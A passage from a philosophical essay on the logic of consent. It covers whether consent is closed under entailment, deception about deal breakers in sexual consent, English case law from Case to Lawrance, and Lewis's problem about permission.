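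Logic doesn't determine what is in $S$. Tilton and Ichikawa imagine that Ravi walks Laura home after a first date and asks "May I kiss you?", and she says she would like that. He may now kiss her on the lips, though neither of them mentioned lips. He may also put his hands on her face, which kissing someone doesn't entail, but not on her breasts. Tilton and Ichikawa attribute this to convention, which determines what a "yes" means when the speaker hasn't been explicit. Once we know what is in $S$, we can use the upward rule only to work out which descriptions of her consent are true.

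### From the general to the specific

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* discusses a patient who lets his doctor draw blood. If both understand this to involve a hypodermic needle in the arm, she may not use another type of needle, put the needle somewhere else, or hug him. But "doing something to someone's body" accurately describes drawing blood, so by the upward rule he has consented to her doing something to his body. If consent also ran downward, he would have consented to the hug and to anything else she might do to his body.

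This is permission explosion with consent in place of permission. Anyone who accepts the upward rule therefore has to reject unrestricted downward closure. *Permissive consent* gives a milder example, in which a train passenger lets a stranger take the seat beside her. Her consent makes it true that someone may take the seat, but a second stranger may not, and the first may not borrow her newspaper.

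Still, consent to an act has to cover some specific ways of doing it, because nobody can do an act without doing it in some particular way. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* discusses a patient called Vincent, who agrees to let Dr Al-Bishi insert a needle into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He imagines an ordinary hypodermic needle, but the biopsy needle is so much wider that he would have refused if he had looked at it, as she invited him to. The paper argues that doctor and patient don't have to picture the same thing. If Freya texts Massimo "I'm outside waiting in my car", and he expects a red Corvette but finds a white Mini, she has still communicated with him successfully. But Vincent clearly hasn't agreed to a gramophone needle, which is also a needle. On the paper's account, a speaker uses a general word like "needle" to mean a narrower category, and communication succeeds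 only if both people have the same category in mind.

The failure of downward closure caused a public scandal at Alder Hey, a hospital in Liverpool. Some parents who had consented to the removal of tissue objected that they hadn't consented to the removal of organs, even though organs consist of tissue. O'Neill (2003), in *Some limits of informed consent*, says that the parents were right as a point of logic. This seems correct, but she uses the case to illustrate a different claim, that people who consent to something need not consent to what it implies. Removing an organ implies removing tissue, but not the reverse, so the parents would have been right even if consent followed every implication. Their case is like that of the visitors who came back at midnight.

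### Packages

Suppose a patient agrees to anaesthesia and surgery. Having both entails having anaesthesia, so by the upward rule she has agreed to anaesthesia. But she surely hasn't agreed to anaesthesia alone. In a similar example from Hodges, Martha may consent to paying a fine and thereby avoiding jail, without consenting to paying a fine.

Strictly, "anaesthesia alone" means anaesthesia without surgery, which the package of anaesthesia and surgery rules out. It follows only that the patient has consented to anaesthesia in the sense that she accepts at least one way of being anaesthetised, namely with surgery to follow. Weinberger's pianist, who ought to play with the window closed, was in much the same position.

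"She consented to anaesthesia" sounds wrong because people usually mention someone's consent to justify what they did. If an anaesthetist puts the patient to sleep for practice and then says that she consented to anaesthesia, he is offering her consent as a defence, but it doesn't justify what he did. The report is still true if "consented to" means "consented to in some way", and it is better to accept that reading and keep the upward rule. The alternative is to count a report of consent as true only if it would justify every act that fits the description. "She consented to anaesthesia" would then be false, but so would "She consented to anaesthesia and surgery", because a surgeon could do both and operate on the wrong knee. The package would therefore not refute the rule, and hardly any report of consent would be true, which is the problem we met with the open reading of permission.

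The package of anaesthesia and surgery does raise a difficulty about time, however. Suppose the surgeon faints once the patient is asleep, and the hospital calls off the operation. The patient has had anaesthesia without surgery, but the anaesthetist doesn't seem to have wronged her. He would have wronged her if he had known all along that the surgeon had gone home. She therefore agreed to something more like anaesthesia for the sake of surgery than a conjunction of two events, and this includes cases where the plan fails through nobody's fault. A logic that puts "and" between two sentences about what happens can't express this.

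### Hodges's puzzles

Hodges has further examples that seem to break the obvious rules of inference for consent:

- Martha can consent to her girlfriend Jane's driving her home, when Jane is drunk, without consenting to a drunk driver's driving her home.
- She can agree to hair dye, and agree to face paint, without agreeing to the two together, since that would be overkill.
- She can consent to being paid without consenting to living in a money economy.

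On the other hand, someone who consents to a caress does seem to consent to being touched. Hodges would like to explain this by saying that a caress entails a touch. In a footnote, he credits Sally Haslanger with suggesting that the reason may instead be that a caress is a *way* of being touched.

His solution relies on his view that a person always consents to one thing rather than to certain alternatives. He borrows the method from Frank Jackson's 1985 theory of "ought", on which "It ought to be that $A$" is true if things would be better with $A$ than with any of the alternatives in play. That theory has an answer to the Good Samaritan paradox. "I ought to help the wounded man" compares helping him with leaving him there, while "There ought to be a wounded man" compares his being wounded with nobody's being wounded. Since the two sentences involve different alternatives, the first can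 be true and the second false, even though helping a wounded man entails that there is one.

The same goes for Martha. If we ask whether she consented to Jane's driving her home, the alternatives are that someone else drives her or that nobody does. If we ask whether she consented to Jane's driving her home drunk, the alternatives include Jane's driving her home sober.

Hodges concludes that we shouldn't ask when consent to $X$ entails consent to $Y$. We should ask when consent to $X$ rather than $X_1, X_2, \ldots$ entails consent to $Y$ rather than $Y_1, Y_2, \ldots$ Let $F(X; \{X_i\})$ be the range of situations to which someone gives up her right to object by giving the first consent. His answer is that the entailment holds if

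$$F(Y; \{Y_i\}) \subset F(X; \{X_i\})$$

and if, in communicating that she gives up the right over the larger range, she also communicates that she gives it up over the smaller one.

He applies this to the caress, asking whether consenting to being caressed rather than left alone entails consenting to being touched rather than left alone. He answers that it does for some ways of being touched, such as an attempted caress that turns into a scratch, but not for others, such as a punch.

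On this answer, Hodges disagrees with Tilton and Ichikawa about the inference from "caressed" to "touched", natural as it seemed. His condition licenses inferences from a larger range to a smaller one. If the range for "touched" includes punches, it isn't part of the range for "caressed", so the condition doesn't license the inference. Tilton and Ichikawa's rule licenses it immediately. But they would all agree that the scratch is covered and the punch isn't. They differ over whether "She consented to being touched" requires her to have accepted some way of being touched, as in weak permission, or every way in a certain range, as in the open reading.

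Most of the puzzles don't need hidden alternatives. Permission was never closed under conjunction, even in standard deontic logic, so we should expect the case of the hair and the face. Being paid entails that there is money, but it isn't a way of living in a money economy, so a rule about more specific ways of doing something doesn't apply. Martha also has no right that others not live in a money economy, so she has nothing to give up. (Hodges himself observes that it sounds strained to speak of consenting to something over which one has no claim.)

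The alternatives are more useful when people want to say both that someone consented and that she didn't. In an example Hodges takes from Robin West, Lana enters a sexual relationship with a man to protect herself against violence from other men. On Hodges's account, she consented to the relationship rather than to facing that violence, but she did not consent to it rather than to living in a society where women without partners are safe. The two statements are compatible, and it would be hard to express both by listing the acts her consent covers.

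### An argument from duties

Direct discussions of the logic of consent seem to be rare. Tilton and Ichikawa complain that philosophers have concentrated on whether an agreement counts as valid consent and neglected what is being agreed to. The best-known view about entailment is O'Neill's. *Informed consent and referential opacity* (Manson 2013), a chapter in a book on her work, is devoted to the subject.

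O'Neill holds that consent is a propositional attitude, like believing or hoping, and that we consent to a proposition describing an act. If $A$ entails $B$ but I don't see that it does, I can consent to $A$ without consenting to $B$. In an earlier article, *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, O'Neill (2001) concludes from this that consent doesn't transfer to the logical implications, causal consequences or more specific aspects of what we consent to. We therefore consent to "rather little", O'Neill argues, and so consent can legitimate rather little.

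She may well be right about the attitude. But there is an argument that the *permission* Ben gets from Ana must be upward closed, whatever is true of her state of mind:

1. After Ana consents, Ben can do $A$ without wronging her.
2. Ben can't do $A$ without doing $B$.
3. Suppose he still had an unqualified duty to Ana not to do $B$, meaning a duty not to do it in any way whatsoever. Then he would breach that duty whenever he did $A$, and so he would wrong her.
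4. So he has no unqualified duty to her not to do $B$.

The third step assumes only that someone who does $A$ has thereby done $B$, and that doing what one has a duty not to do is a breach. It doesn't assume that a duty against $B$ generates a further duty against $A$, which would be circular because upward closure for permission is equivalent to a similar principle about prohibitions. Broome made the same point about the Thursday camper.

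The first step is more open to doubt. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defines valid consent to an act as consent by which a person waives her right against that act. Someone can waive one right and keep another that the act would also violate. Suppose Ana says "Take the bicycle, but stay out of my shed", forgetting that the bicycle is in the shed. She has waived her right against Ben's using the bicycle but kept her right against his going into the shed, so he can't yet fetch the bicycle without wronging her. The argument shows that what Ben can do without wronging Ana is closed under entailment, which is a claim about all her rights against him taken together. It doesn't show that the rights she has waived are closed under entailment.

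For the same reason, the argument doesn't settle which of two conflicting claims about consent we should reject. Suppose Martha lets Jane drive her home, not knowing that Jane is drunk, and has never waived her right not to be driven by drunk drivers. We could conclude either that Jane has no unqualified duty not to drive her home drunk or that Jane didn't have permission to drive her home tonight. The second conclusion seems better. Upward closure rules out only the case in which Jane may drive Martha home and yet, being drunk, has a duty to Martha not to.

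It also matters that the duties are owed to the same person. If Ben can reach the shed only through Carla's garden, Ana's consent does not change his duties to Carla. Neither taking the bicycle nor crossing the garden wrongs Ana, but Ben may still need Carla's consent to cross.

The conclusion is only that Ben loses the *unqualified* duty against $B$. He can keep any number of qualified ones. A surgeon who may anaesthetise a patient and operate on her has no duty to her never to anaesthetise her, but he still has a duty not to do so without meaning to operate. Likewise, the argument supports the Ross inference for Ben's permission to borrow the bicycle, but it doesn't remove his duty not to sell it.

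If this is right, O'Neill's conclusion that consent legitimates little doesn't follow from its failure to transfer to logical implications. A patient who agrees to have her appendix removed may never have thought about the fact that this involves removing part of her intestine. The surgeon needs no second consent for that, because he can't do the one without the other. (If she would have been horrified to learn it, we might doubt that she understood the operation well enough to consent to it, but then the problem is with the first step.)

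The argument does not cover more specific aspects of an act, such as which of the many ways of removing an appendix the surgeon may choose. Nobody can list every such detail on a form, and patients who face too many boxes stop reading them. O'Neill sensibly suggests giving people a limited amount of accurate information, with easy ways to ask for more, and letting them withdraw their consent where that is still possible.

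### Consequences and gambles

The argument from duties also applies to consequences that don't follow by logic alone. Suppose a surgeon can't operate without leaving a scar. If the patient's consent lets him operate without wronging her, then he has no unqualified duty not to scar her. She may still say that she never consented to a scar. O'Neill describes a similar case, in which someone consents to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean. O'Neill says that this person has not consented to receiving the bad news.

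Risks are different, because the act can take place without the bad outcome. Liberto (2017), in *Intention and sexual consent*, uses gambles to argue that we can consent to something without intending all its features. In one case, which Tilton and Ichikawa quote, a woman has sex knowing there is a small chance of pregnancy, and she becomes pregnant. She would have refused if she had known this would happen. Liberto concludes that she consented to the gamble, and so to the sex, but not to the impregnation.

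This case is consistent with upward closure, although it looks like a counterexample at first. She consented to the sex that made her pregnant but not to becoming pregnant, and having sex doesn't entail becoming pregnant. "Having sex that leads to pregnancy" does entail it, but she never consented to the act under that description, only to an act that might or might not lead to pregnancy.

The argument from duties doesn't settle whether her partner breached a duty to her, because its second step fails. He could have had sex with her without making her pregnant. But if he had an unqualified duty to her not to cause a pregnancy, he would wrong her whenever he caused one, even if he had done exactly what they agreed, and her consent would be worth very little to him. More plausibly, she let him run this risk, and he has a duty not to make it greater than she agreed to. Liberto suggests that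 people's intentions about a sexual encounter may not match their rights concerning it. A woman may very much intend not to become pregnant without having a right against her partner that an agreed risk never materialise. Tilton and Ichikawa similarly observe that many people would have declined disappointing sex if they had known how it would turn out, but that such sex violates nobody's rights.

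Accepting a risk doesn't settle who must cover the loss. If Ana lets Ben leave her bicycle at the station, knowing that someone could steal it, she has accepted the risk of theft. But she hasn't consented to the theft, and the thief wrongs her just as much. She may also have made it clear that Ben must replace the bicycle if it disappears. He would then owe her a replacement even though he did nothing wrong by leaving it there.

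### Consent to alternatives

If Ana tells Ben, "Take the bicycle or the car," he can infer that he may take the car. Taking the car is a more specific act than taking the bicycle or the car, so consent to an act sometimes extends to a more specific one. The free choice inference seems as natural for consent as for other permissions, probably for the same reason that limits what "needle" covers. Ana mentioned both vehicles and said nothing more, so they both understand that she is letting him pick. Ben could have inferred the same thing without an "or" if she had said "Take one of the vehicles" when the bicycle and the car were both in the drive.

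But "or" doesn't always give the choice to the person who receives the consent. If Ana tells Ben, "You can take the bicycle or the car, and I'll tell you which on Friday", she keeps the choice for herself, and he may take neither until she tells him. She could also have him toss a coin, with heads for the bicycle and tails for the car. If it lands heads, he may not take the car, even though she agreed to an arrangement that could have allowed it.

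Liberto's gamble has the same form as the coin toss. The woman consents to sex that leads to pregnancy or sex that doesn't, and chance decides which. If the free choice principle applied here, she would have consented to sex that leads to pregnancy, and a partner who could secretly control the outcome would be free to make her pregnant, which he plainly isn't. So her consent to $A$ or $B$ implies consent to each only if she has left the choice to him.

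Even when Ben has the choice, it might not extend to taking both, just as Martha's consent did not. If it doesn't, Ben has no duty to leave the bicycle and no duty to leave the car, but he has a duty to leave one of them. If he takes the bicycle in the morning and comes back for the car at noon, whether he may take it depends on whether he has returned the bicycle and whether Ana meant him to choose once or as often as he liked.

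## Does consent given under one description cover the same act under another?

Ana's tap is leaking, so she rings a plumbing firm. When a man knocks and calls out "Plumber!", she shouts from upstairs, "The plumber may come in." She doesn't know that the firm has sent Karl, whom she barred from the house last year. May Karl come in?

There are two ways to understand what Ana said. On the *de re* reading (Latin for "about the thing"), she is letting in a particular person, who happens to be the plumber. On the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), she is letting in whoever fits the description. If $C$ means "Ana consents to its being the case that", $Lx$ means "$x$ is the plumber" and $Ex$ means "$x$ comes in", the two readings are

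$$\exists x (Lx \wedge C\,Ex) \quad \text{and} \quad C\,\exists x (Lx \wedge Ex)$$

The description takes wide scope over the consent on the first reading and narrow scope on the second, just as "the bicycle that Ben crashes" could take either scope relative to a permission.

Suppose Karl hurts his back on the doorstep and the firm sends Dora to replace him. On the de dicto reading, Dora may come in because she is now the plumber, and Karl no longer may. On the de re reading, Karl may still come in, but Dora has to ask for permission.

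But Karl is both the man at the door and the plumber, so both readings let him in when he first knocks. To keep him out, we have to read a further condition into Ana's words, such as "unless it's someone I have barred". Philosophers disagree about when we may do this. Most discuss it in connection with deception and sex, where a mistake about the other person can be very serious.

### Deal breakers

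Dougherty (2013) argues in *Sex, Lies, and Consent* that deceiving someone about a deal breaker always defeats their consent. A deal breaker is a feature that makes a person unwilling, all things considered, to go ahead. Karl's identity is a deal breaker for Ana, but the colour of his van isn't, even if she finds it ugly.

In Dougherty's main example, Aisha asks whether she can leave her dog, a chihuahua, in his flat. She knows he loathes chihuahuas, so she says it is a Great Dane, and he hands over his key. When he comes home to a chihuahua and complains, she answers that he agreed to let her dog in. Dougherty replies that agreeing to admit some dog is not agreeing to admit *that* dog.

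Dougherty then weakens the example step by step. If he had said "as long as it isn't a chihuahua", Aisha would obviously lack his consent. She still lacks it if he says nothing but she knows how he feels, or if she isn't sure and lies in case he objects. In another example, Victoria is a hippie who wants to sleep only with people who share her love of peace and animals. Chloe, a soldier who likes animals only to eat or to hunt, gets her to agree to sex by posing as an animal-loving humanitarian. Dougherty thinks Chloe also lacks Victoria's consent. Many people would call this a minor wrong compared with impersonating someone's husband. Dougherty suspects that they are ranking some reasons for refusing sex as better than others, when it should be up to Victoria which features matter to her.

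Dougherty's explanation is that we waive exactly the rights we intend to waive, and that our intentions have limits we never think about. Someone who sets out to buy a puppy doesn't intend to buy a rabid one, even if rabies never crosses her mind. He concludes that we consent to an event only if we would still be happy to go along with it whichever of its features we learned about.

This makes consent to a particular event transparent. "The plumber comes in" and "Karl comes in" describe the same event, which has the same features whichever words we use. So Ana consents to it under both descriptions or under neither, and on Dougherty's view she consents under neither. He acknowledges that the account requires us to identify events and their features, but thinks we can mostly rely on intuition to do so.

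It also makes consent rather rare. Suppose Courtney lets Candace store some antique skis in her basement. Neither of them knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that Courtney didn't validly consent. He argues that Candace seems innocent only because her ignorance excuses her. If Candace had known about the skis and about Courtney's feelings, we would say she had no consent. What Candace knows can't affect whether Courtney consented, so there was no consent in the original case either.

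Tilton and Ichikawa object that a person's reaction to a single fact is a poor guide to what she agreed to. They compare Dougherty's view to the theory that you know something only if there is no fact that would make you stop believing it. Such facts are easy to construct, even for perfectly good knowledge, and the same recipe works for consent:

1. Ana would let in only a qualified plumber. She is fairly sure that the man at the door is qualified, and he is.
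2. She is equally sure that her sister is at home, but her sister is in Peru.
3. So it is true that either her sister is in Peru or the plumber is unqualified.
4. If Ana learned only this, she would realise that she was wrong about one of two things without knowing which, and she would send the plumber away.

The fact in step 3 is a deal breaker on a simple reading of the term, but it is absurd to say that this fact stops Ana from consenting to a visit from a qualified plumber.

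Dougherty could reply that the whereabouts of Ana's sister are not a feature of the visit, and that we should ask what Ana would decide if she knew all the visit's features at once. This also handles a more realistic case. Janet would never sleep with a registered Republican. Ted is one, but only so that he can vote for the most liberal candidate in his state's Republican primary, and Janet wouldn't mind if she knew why he had registered.

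But the reply doesn't work for Liberto's gamble on pregnancy, because the woman would have refused if she had known everything about how the encounter would turn out.

### A different act

Tilton and Ichikawa discuss four cases, in each of which the person deceived would have refused if she or he had known the truth:

- *Identity*. Don disguises himself as Thea's husband, Alfred, and Thea agrees to sex because she thinks he is Alfred.
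- *Condom*. Evelyn and Bryson agree to have sex with a condom. Bryson is lying about his willingness to use one, and removes it without her noticing.
- *Interest*. Franklin wants only casual encounters but says on a dating app that he is looking for a long-term partner. George agrees to sex with him, thinking that he might be one.
- *Taste*. Caroline thinks the art at Shondra's daughter's show is stupid, but tells Shondra that she enjoyed it. The date goes well and they sleep together.

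On Dougherty's view, none of the four consented. Tilton and Ichikawa think that Thea and Evelyn did not consent but that George and Shondra did, although Franklin and Caroline may have wronged them in other ways.

They explain the difference by what each person agreed to. Thea agreed to sex with Alfred, and Evelyn to sex with a condom. Each gave valid consent, but to something other than what happened. Lawyers similarly distinguish lying to someone about why she should sign a contract from getting her to sign one by telling her it is a Christmas card.

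Tilton and Ichikawa support this with two variations on the case. In the first, Bryson lies but then changes his mind and uses the condom after all. He would not have violated Evelyn's sexual rights, so she must have validly consented to something. In the second, he is sincere when she agrees, but later changes his mind and removes the condom without telling her. He didn't deceive her about his intentions when she agreed, but the violation is the same. Neither verdict is easy to explain if the original case is a violation because his lie made her consent invalid.

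They also think Bryson violates Evelyn's consent even if she wouldn't have minded. They count this against Dougherty, since the missing condom is then not a deal breaker for her. But Dougherty could agree with them, because his test gives only a necessary condition for consent. If Evelyn intended to permit only sex with a condom, she waived her rights only against that.

Thea said "Yes, I'll have sex with you" to Don, whom she took to be Alfred, her regular partner. Since "you" normally refers to the person addressed, we need a reason to think she agreed to sex with Alfred. Tilton and Ichikawa's reason is that, by convention, a "yes" in such circumstances is an agreement to sex with one's regular partner. Thea could override the convention by saying that she is willing whether or not he is who he appears to be. A de re reading of her words doesn't settle whom she agreed to have sex with,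 because they could be about either the man in front of her or the man she takes him to be.

Conventions also explain why some conditions need stating and others don't. If Evelyn hands Bryson a condom and then consents to sex, her consent is limited to sex with a condom. If she hands him a stormtrooper helmet, he may take it off later unless she has said that it matters. Earlier statements can also limit consent. In a Canadian case, a woman told a man that she insisted on condoms, and they used one. Later that night, they had sex again without discussing it, and he didn't use one. The appeal court held that, on the facts she alleged, her consent was to sex with a condom.

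By the same reasoning, Karl probably may not come in if he knows about the ban. Ana told him to stay away, and people don't ordinarily take an instruction shouted downstairs to an unseen plumber as lifting such a ban. But suppose Karl was never barred, and Ana would have refused him only because he supports a rival football club. On Dougherty's view, he still lacks her consent. Tilton and Ichikawa would presumably say he has it, since permission for a plumber to come in doesn't conventionally exclude plumbers who support a rival club.

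Dougherty argues against letting ordinary expectations decide what someone has consented to. Impersonating husbands would be no less wrong if it became so common that it surprised nobody. This is true, but Tilton and Ichikawa don't infer what people agree to from how often others deceive them, and they think most people can be mistaken about a convention. Their example is an Irish rape trial in which the defence pointed to the complainant's underwear. Wearing particular underwear doesn't signify consent, even if some people think it does.

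A more worrying possibility is that the conventions themselves are bad. Suppose that in some community a plain "yes" excludes sex with a transgender person. Trans people there would have to disclose that they are trans, which could expose them to violence, or else have sex without their partner's consent. Tilton and Ichikawa accept this implication of their view and say it shows why people should change such conventions. They don't think their own social circles have this convention. They suggest that conventions elsewhere may be unsettled, in which case there may be no definite answer to whether someone consented.

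### Mistakes and rights

Liberto argues that people can intend to consent to sex with someone under a certain description, de re rather than de dicto. I take this to mean that someone can use a description to pick out a person without making every part of it a condition. For example, if Ana says "The nice young man may come in" and he turns out to be forty, he may still come in, because she used the description only to indicate whom she meant.

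This resembles the dispute about whether permission is transparent, but a de re reading doesn't by itself make the mistake harmless. In *Identity*, Thea is mistaken about who he is. So Liberto also relies on the gap between our intentions and our rights, which she thinks may allow consent to remain valid even when the person consenting was deceived about a deal breaker.

Ana, for example, has a right to decide who enters her house, and she can turn anyone away for any reason, including the football club they support. It doesn't follow that, once she has let a plumber in, she has a further right that he not support the wrong club. Similarly, Shondra has a right to refuse sex with Caroline for any reason, including Caroline's taste in art, but she may have no right that her partners share her own taste.

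Dougherty would reply that this underestimates people's rights over their bodies, which he thinks extend "down to the very last detail" of what touches them. He argues that if Victoria may refuse soldiers, she may also make her consent depend on whether someone is a soldier. That seems right when she states the condition. If she says nothing, the question is whether her right to *impose* a condition means that the condition already applies. One can coherently deny this, as Liberto's approach suggests, without thinking that Victoria's reasons are bad. But the approach then needs an independent account of which features our rights cover, or it will only restate our judgments about the cases.

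Ichikawa (2023) raises a similar worry about Liberto's later book in *Review of Green Light Ethics, by Hallie Liberto*. In the book, Liberto holds that consenting to an act isn't waiving a right. On this view, Ana keeps her authority over her house while the plumber is in it, and he respects that authority by acting as she allows. Ichikawa finds this plausible but says he would need more detail about which areas of life people have such authority over.

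As a young man, Dougherty agreed to a biopsy, thinking it was an internal examination, and assured the staff that he knew what the word meant. Liberto says that he didn't consent, because the physical actions he had in mind were very different from those the surgeons performed. Ichikawa isn't convinced, because philosophers of language usually hold that people who use a technical term defer to experts about its meaning. That is why someone who is badly confused about arthritis can still have beliefs about it. On this view, Dougherty may have consented to a biopsy even though he didn't know what one was.

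The same review describes an older proposal by Heidi Hurd and Larry Alexander that consent covers an act only if the act matches the consenter's description of it. The description usually includes who the other person is but not whether pregnancy will result. Ichikawa points out that people often don't have a definite enough description in mind. When Ana called out "The plumber may come in", she probably had neither "this man" nor "whoever the firm has sent" in mind.

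### How the law draws the line

English judges have dealt with similar questions since the nineteenth century. *R v Thursfield*, from the Court of the King's Bench, reports the case of Bernard Saunders, in which a man got into a married woman's bed and led her to believe that he was her husband. The court held that this was not rape, since she had consented, although only because of her mistake.

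In the Crown Court's *The Queen v William Case* (1850), a doctor in Dover had sexual intercourse with a young patient by pretending it was treatment, and she didn't resist because she believed him. His lawyer argued that she had consented. The trial judge, the Recorder, told the jury to acquit if they thought she had, but distinguished consent from not resisting solely because she believed it was treatment. The doctor's conviction for assault stood, and the report leaves open whether he was also guilty of rape.

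*Sexual Offences and Defined Consent* (Murray, 2023) traces the different-act idea back to this case, in which the Chief Justice said that the patient had consented to one thing and the doctor had done "another materially different". In 1877, the courts upheld a rape conviction on similar facts. In *Clarence* (1888), they rejected the general rule that fraud defeats consent, and held that it does so only when the person is ignorant of the nature of the act, as with the false treatment, or when a man impersonates a woman's husband. Judges explained the impersonation exception by saying that marital and adulterous intercourse differ in their moral nature.

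The same bodily movements can fit both descriptions. In *Regina v Tabassum* (2000), a man pretended to have medical qualifications so that women would let him examine their breasts. They agreed and knew what he would touch, but the court held that they had not consented, because they had agreed to a medical examination by a practitioner and he did not give them one.

The Sexual Offences Act 2003 turned both exceptions into presumptions, in a section headed *Conclusive presumptions about consent*. A court must conclude that the complainant did not consent if the defendant intentionally did either of the following:

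- deceived the complainant about "the nature or purpose of the relevant act";
- induced the complainant to consent by "impersonating a person known personally to the complainant".

The official notes to the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* (2003) give the examples of a false medical reason and someone posing as the complainant's partner. The second presumption is odd because it describes a person whom the defendant has induced to consent and then presumes that she did not consent. "Consent" must mean saying yes in the first use and legally valid consent in the second.

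The second presumption is also narrower than it looks, because it requires posing as someone in particular rather than just hiding one's identity. In the example of Ana's front door, it would cover Karl if he pretended to be the plumber she has known for years, but not if he merely kept quiet about being Karl. According to LCCSA's *R v B* (2013), the Court of Appeal interpreted the presumptions strictly in a case where a man used false identities to get his girlfriend to perform sexual acts over a web link. It held that the trial judge was wrong to put the presumptions to the jury without analysing the word "purpose" or explaining that deception about identity was not enough.

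Most cases therefore depend on the Act's general definition, which the Court of Appeal quotes in the National Archives' *Lawrance, R. v* (2020). Under it, people consent if they agree by choice and have the freedom and capacity to make that choice. Lawrance had lied about having had a vasectomy, and a jury convicted him of rape. Murray reports that the Court of Appeal overturned the conviction because the lie concerned the risks and consequences of sex rather than its physical performance. A lie negates consent only if it is closely connected with the nature or purpose of the act. The courts have found this connection when a man secretly removes a condom.

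Murray thinks that judges should not decide what the nature of a sexual act is. In Murray's account of "defined consent", whether someone agreed depends on how that person understood the encounter, including anything they took to be "a defining or crucial feature of that encounter at the time". The woman in *Lawrance* had made it clear that she would agree only if the man had had a vasectomy, so on this account she consented only to sex with an infertile man. The question is then what she thought she was agreeing to, which is a question of fact of a kind that juries often answer.

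Murray's test concerns what a person had in mind, whereas Dougherty's concerns how she would have reacted to the truth. Murray's also excludes mere preconditions. Mark Dsouza has argued that someone who agrees to sex on condition that her partner first washes the dishes hasn't consented if he hasn't washed them. Murray disagrees, because clean dishes aren't part of the sexual encounter.

I doubt this line is as firm as Murray suggests. The accused could have been a customer who never intended to pay, and Murray allows that a sex worker may have consented only to sex with a genuine customer. If "with a genuine customer" can be part of an encounter's description, it isn't obvious why "with someone who has done the dishes" can't be. Chadha's *Conditional Consent* offers a way to separate the two kinds of condition without denying that both matter. Some conditions limit which rights a person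 waives, while others determine whether she waives any. "You may come in if you take off your shoes" might be of the first kind, and "If it rains tomorrow, you may come in" of the second.

Judges have long feared that a broad test would turn every lie told in courtship into rape. Murray answers that a jury must also find that the defendant had no reasonable belief in consent, and that the more unusual a requirement is, the harder this is to prove. Some people's requirements will be bigoted, but Murray thinks respecting their autonomy means respecting choices we find wrong.

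The Criminal Law Reform Now Network (CLRNN) recommends leaving the definition of consent as it is and creating a separate offence of causing a person to engage in sexual activity by deception. A court could then convict without deciding which act the complainant had agreed to. *Consent & Causation* (McJunkin, 2026) finds a wider inconsistency in criminal law. Rape law treats a choice to have sex as autonomous enough even when it was obtained by fraud, but the doctrine of proximate causation, which helps determine who is responsible for an outcome, treats choices made in response to fraud as not autonomous enough.

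### Is it the consent or the permission that is opaque?

Suppose the firm has told Ana to expect a Mr Voss, and she knows Karl only by his first name. She says "Mr Voss may come in", but she would never say "Karl may come in". Since Karl is Mr Voss, her attitude seems opaque, like Lois Lane's belief that Superman can fly.

This is much harder to say about the permission. There is only one man at the door, and if he steps inside, he either wrongs Ana or doesn't. He can't wrong her as Karl while respecting her rights as Mr Voss. Every possible way for Mr Voss to come in is also a way for Karl to come in, so the set of possible acts that her consent covers can't contain one without the other. This agrees with Castañeda's thesis that a person has the same obligations however we describe him.

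So the opacity lies in what Ana has in mind, which may help determine what she permits. The description under which she consents can determine whether Karl gets a permission. Whether he does depends on which theory of consent is right. Dougherty would say he doesn't, because Ana would have refused if she had known who he was. For Tilton and Ichikawa, it depends on what her words meant given the earlier ban. On either view, Karl can't lose a permission just because someone calls him by his other name.

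Tilton and Ichikawa say that the act Thea agreed to and the act that occurred are different acts, but their argument needs only the distinction between kinds of act and particular acts. Thea agreed to a kind of act, sex with Alfred, and what Don did was not an act of that kind. Tilton and Ichikawa say their view doesn't depend on any deep difference between the acts. So they don't need to divide acts as finely as descriptions, which might make "Karl's coming in" and "Mr Voss's coming in" different acts and let Ana permit one without the other.

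"The plumber" behaves differently from "Mr Voss", because someone else could have been the plumber. If Ana's consent is de dicto, it covers possible visits from Dora as well as from Karl, so one can't replace "the plumber" with "Karl" in a statement of what she permitted. But the substitution fails because she gave a general permission, like the rule that the treasurer may sign cheques. Her permission can cover Karl only because he is the plumber, and it stops covering him when Dora takes over.

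## Do logics that treat consent as a change of norms stop the unwanted inferences?

The systems compared so far begin with a permission that is already in place. A logic can also describe how permissions change, as when Ana says "You may borrow the bicycle" and changes what Ben may do. Describing this change does not by itself stop the Ross inference. Ana performed an act of permitting Ben to borrow the bicycle, and no act of permitting him to borrow it or sell it. But once she has spoken, Ben has some collection of permissions, and we can still ask whether a permission to borrow it or sell it follows from them.

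### Lewis's problem about permission

In *A problem about permission*, Lewis (1979) describes the game that Svoboda later adapted. A Master gives orders to a Slave, and a Kibitzer looks on. At each moment some possible worlds are permissible, and the Slave tries to keep the actual world among them. All worlds are permissible when the game begins. If the Master commands $A$, every world where $A$ is false becomes impermissible.

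Permitting is harder. "You may do $A$" is true if $A$ holds in at least one permissible world that is still open to the Slave. If no such world exists when the Master says it, the permissible set has to grow until the sentence is true, but it is unclear by how much.

Suppose the Slave has orders to carry rocks every day of the week and to leave the Master's wine alone. On Thursday the Master gives him permission to do no work on Friday. Some worlds where he rests on Friday must become permissible, but presumably not those where he also rests on Saturday or drinks the wine on Friday. The Master mentioned neither Saturday nor the wine, and "The Slave does no work on Friday" is true in all of these worlds.

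Ben's case needs only four worlds. Let $A$ be "Ben borrows the bicycle" and $C$ be "Ben takes the car".

- $n$: Ben takes neither.
- $a$: he takes only the bicycle.
- $c$: he takes only the car.
- $ac$: he takes both.

Before Ana speaks, only $n$ is permissible. When she says "You may borrow the bicycle", the permissible set should keep $n$ and gain one or more worlds, all of them ones where he borrows the bicycle. It could become $\{n, a\}$, $\{n, ac\}$ or $\{n, a, ac\}$. We want $\{n, a\}$, but the sentence $A$ doesn't distinguish it from the other two.

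Adding as few worlds as possible doesn't help, because $\{n, ac\}$ is just as small. Lewis also points out that in a realistic case this policy would leave the Slave exactly one way to spend his holiday. If we added the worlds most similar to the permissible ones, he would probably have to spend it lifting weights at the gymnasium, since that is the closest thing to carrying rocks. Adding the worlds that were closest to being permissible would require knowing how closeness changes with each command and permission, which is the original problem again. The Slave can't rely on the Master's purposes either, because if he knew them well enough to work out what she had permitted, he would hardly need her instructions.

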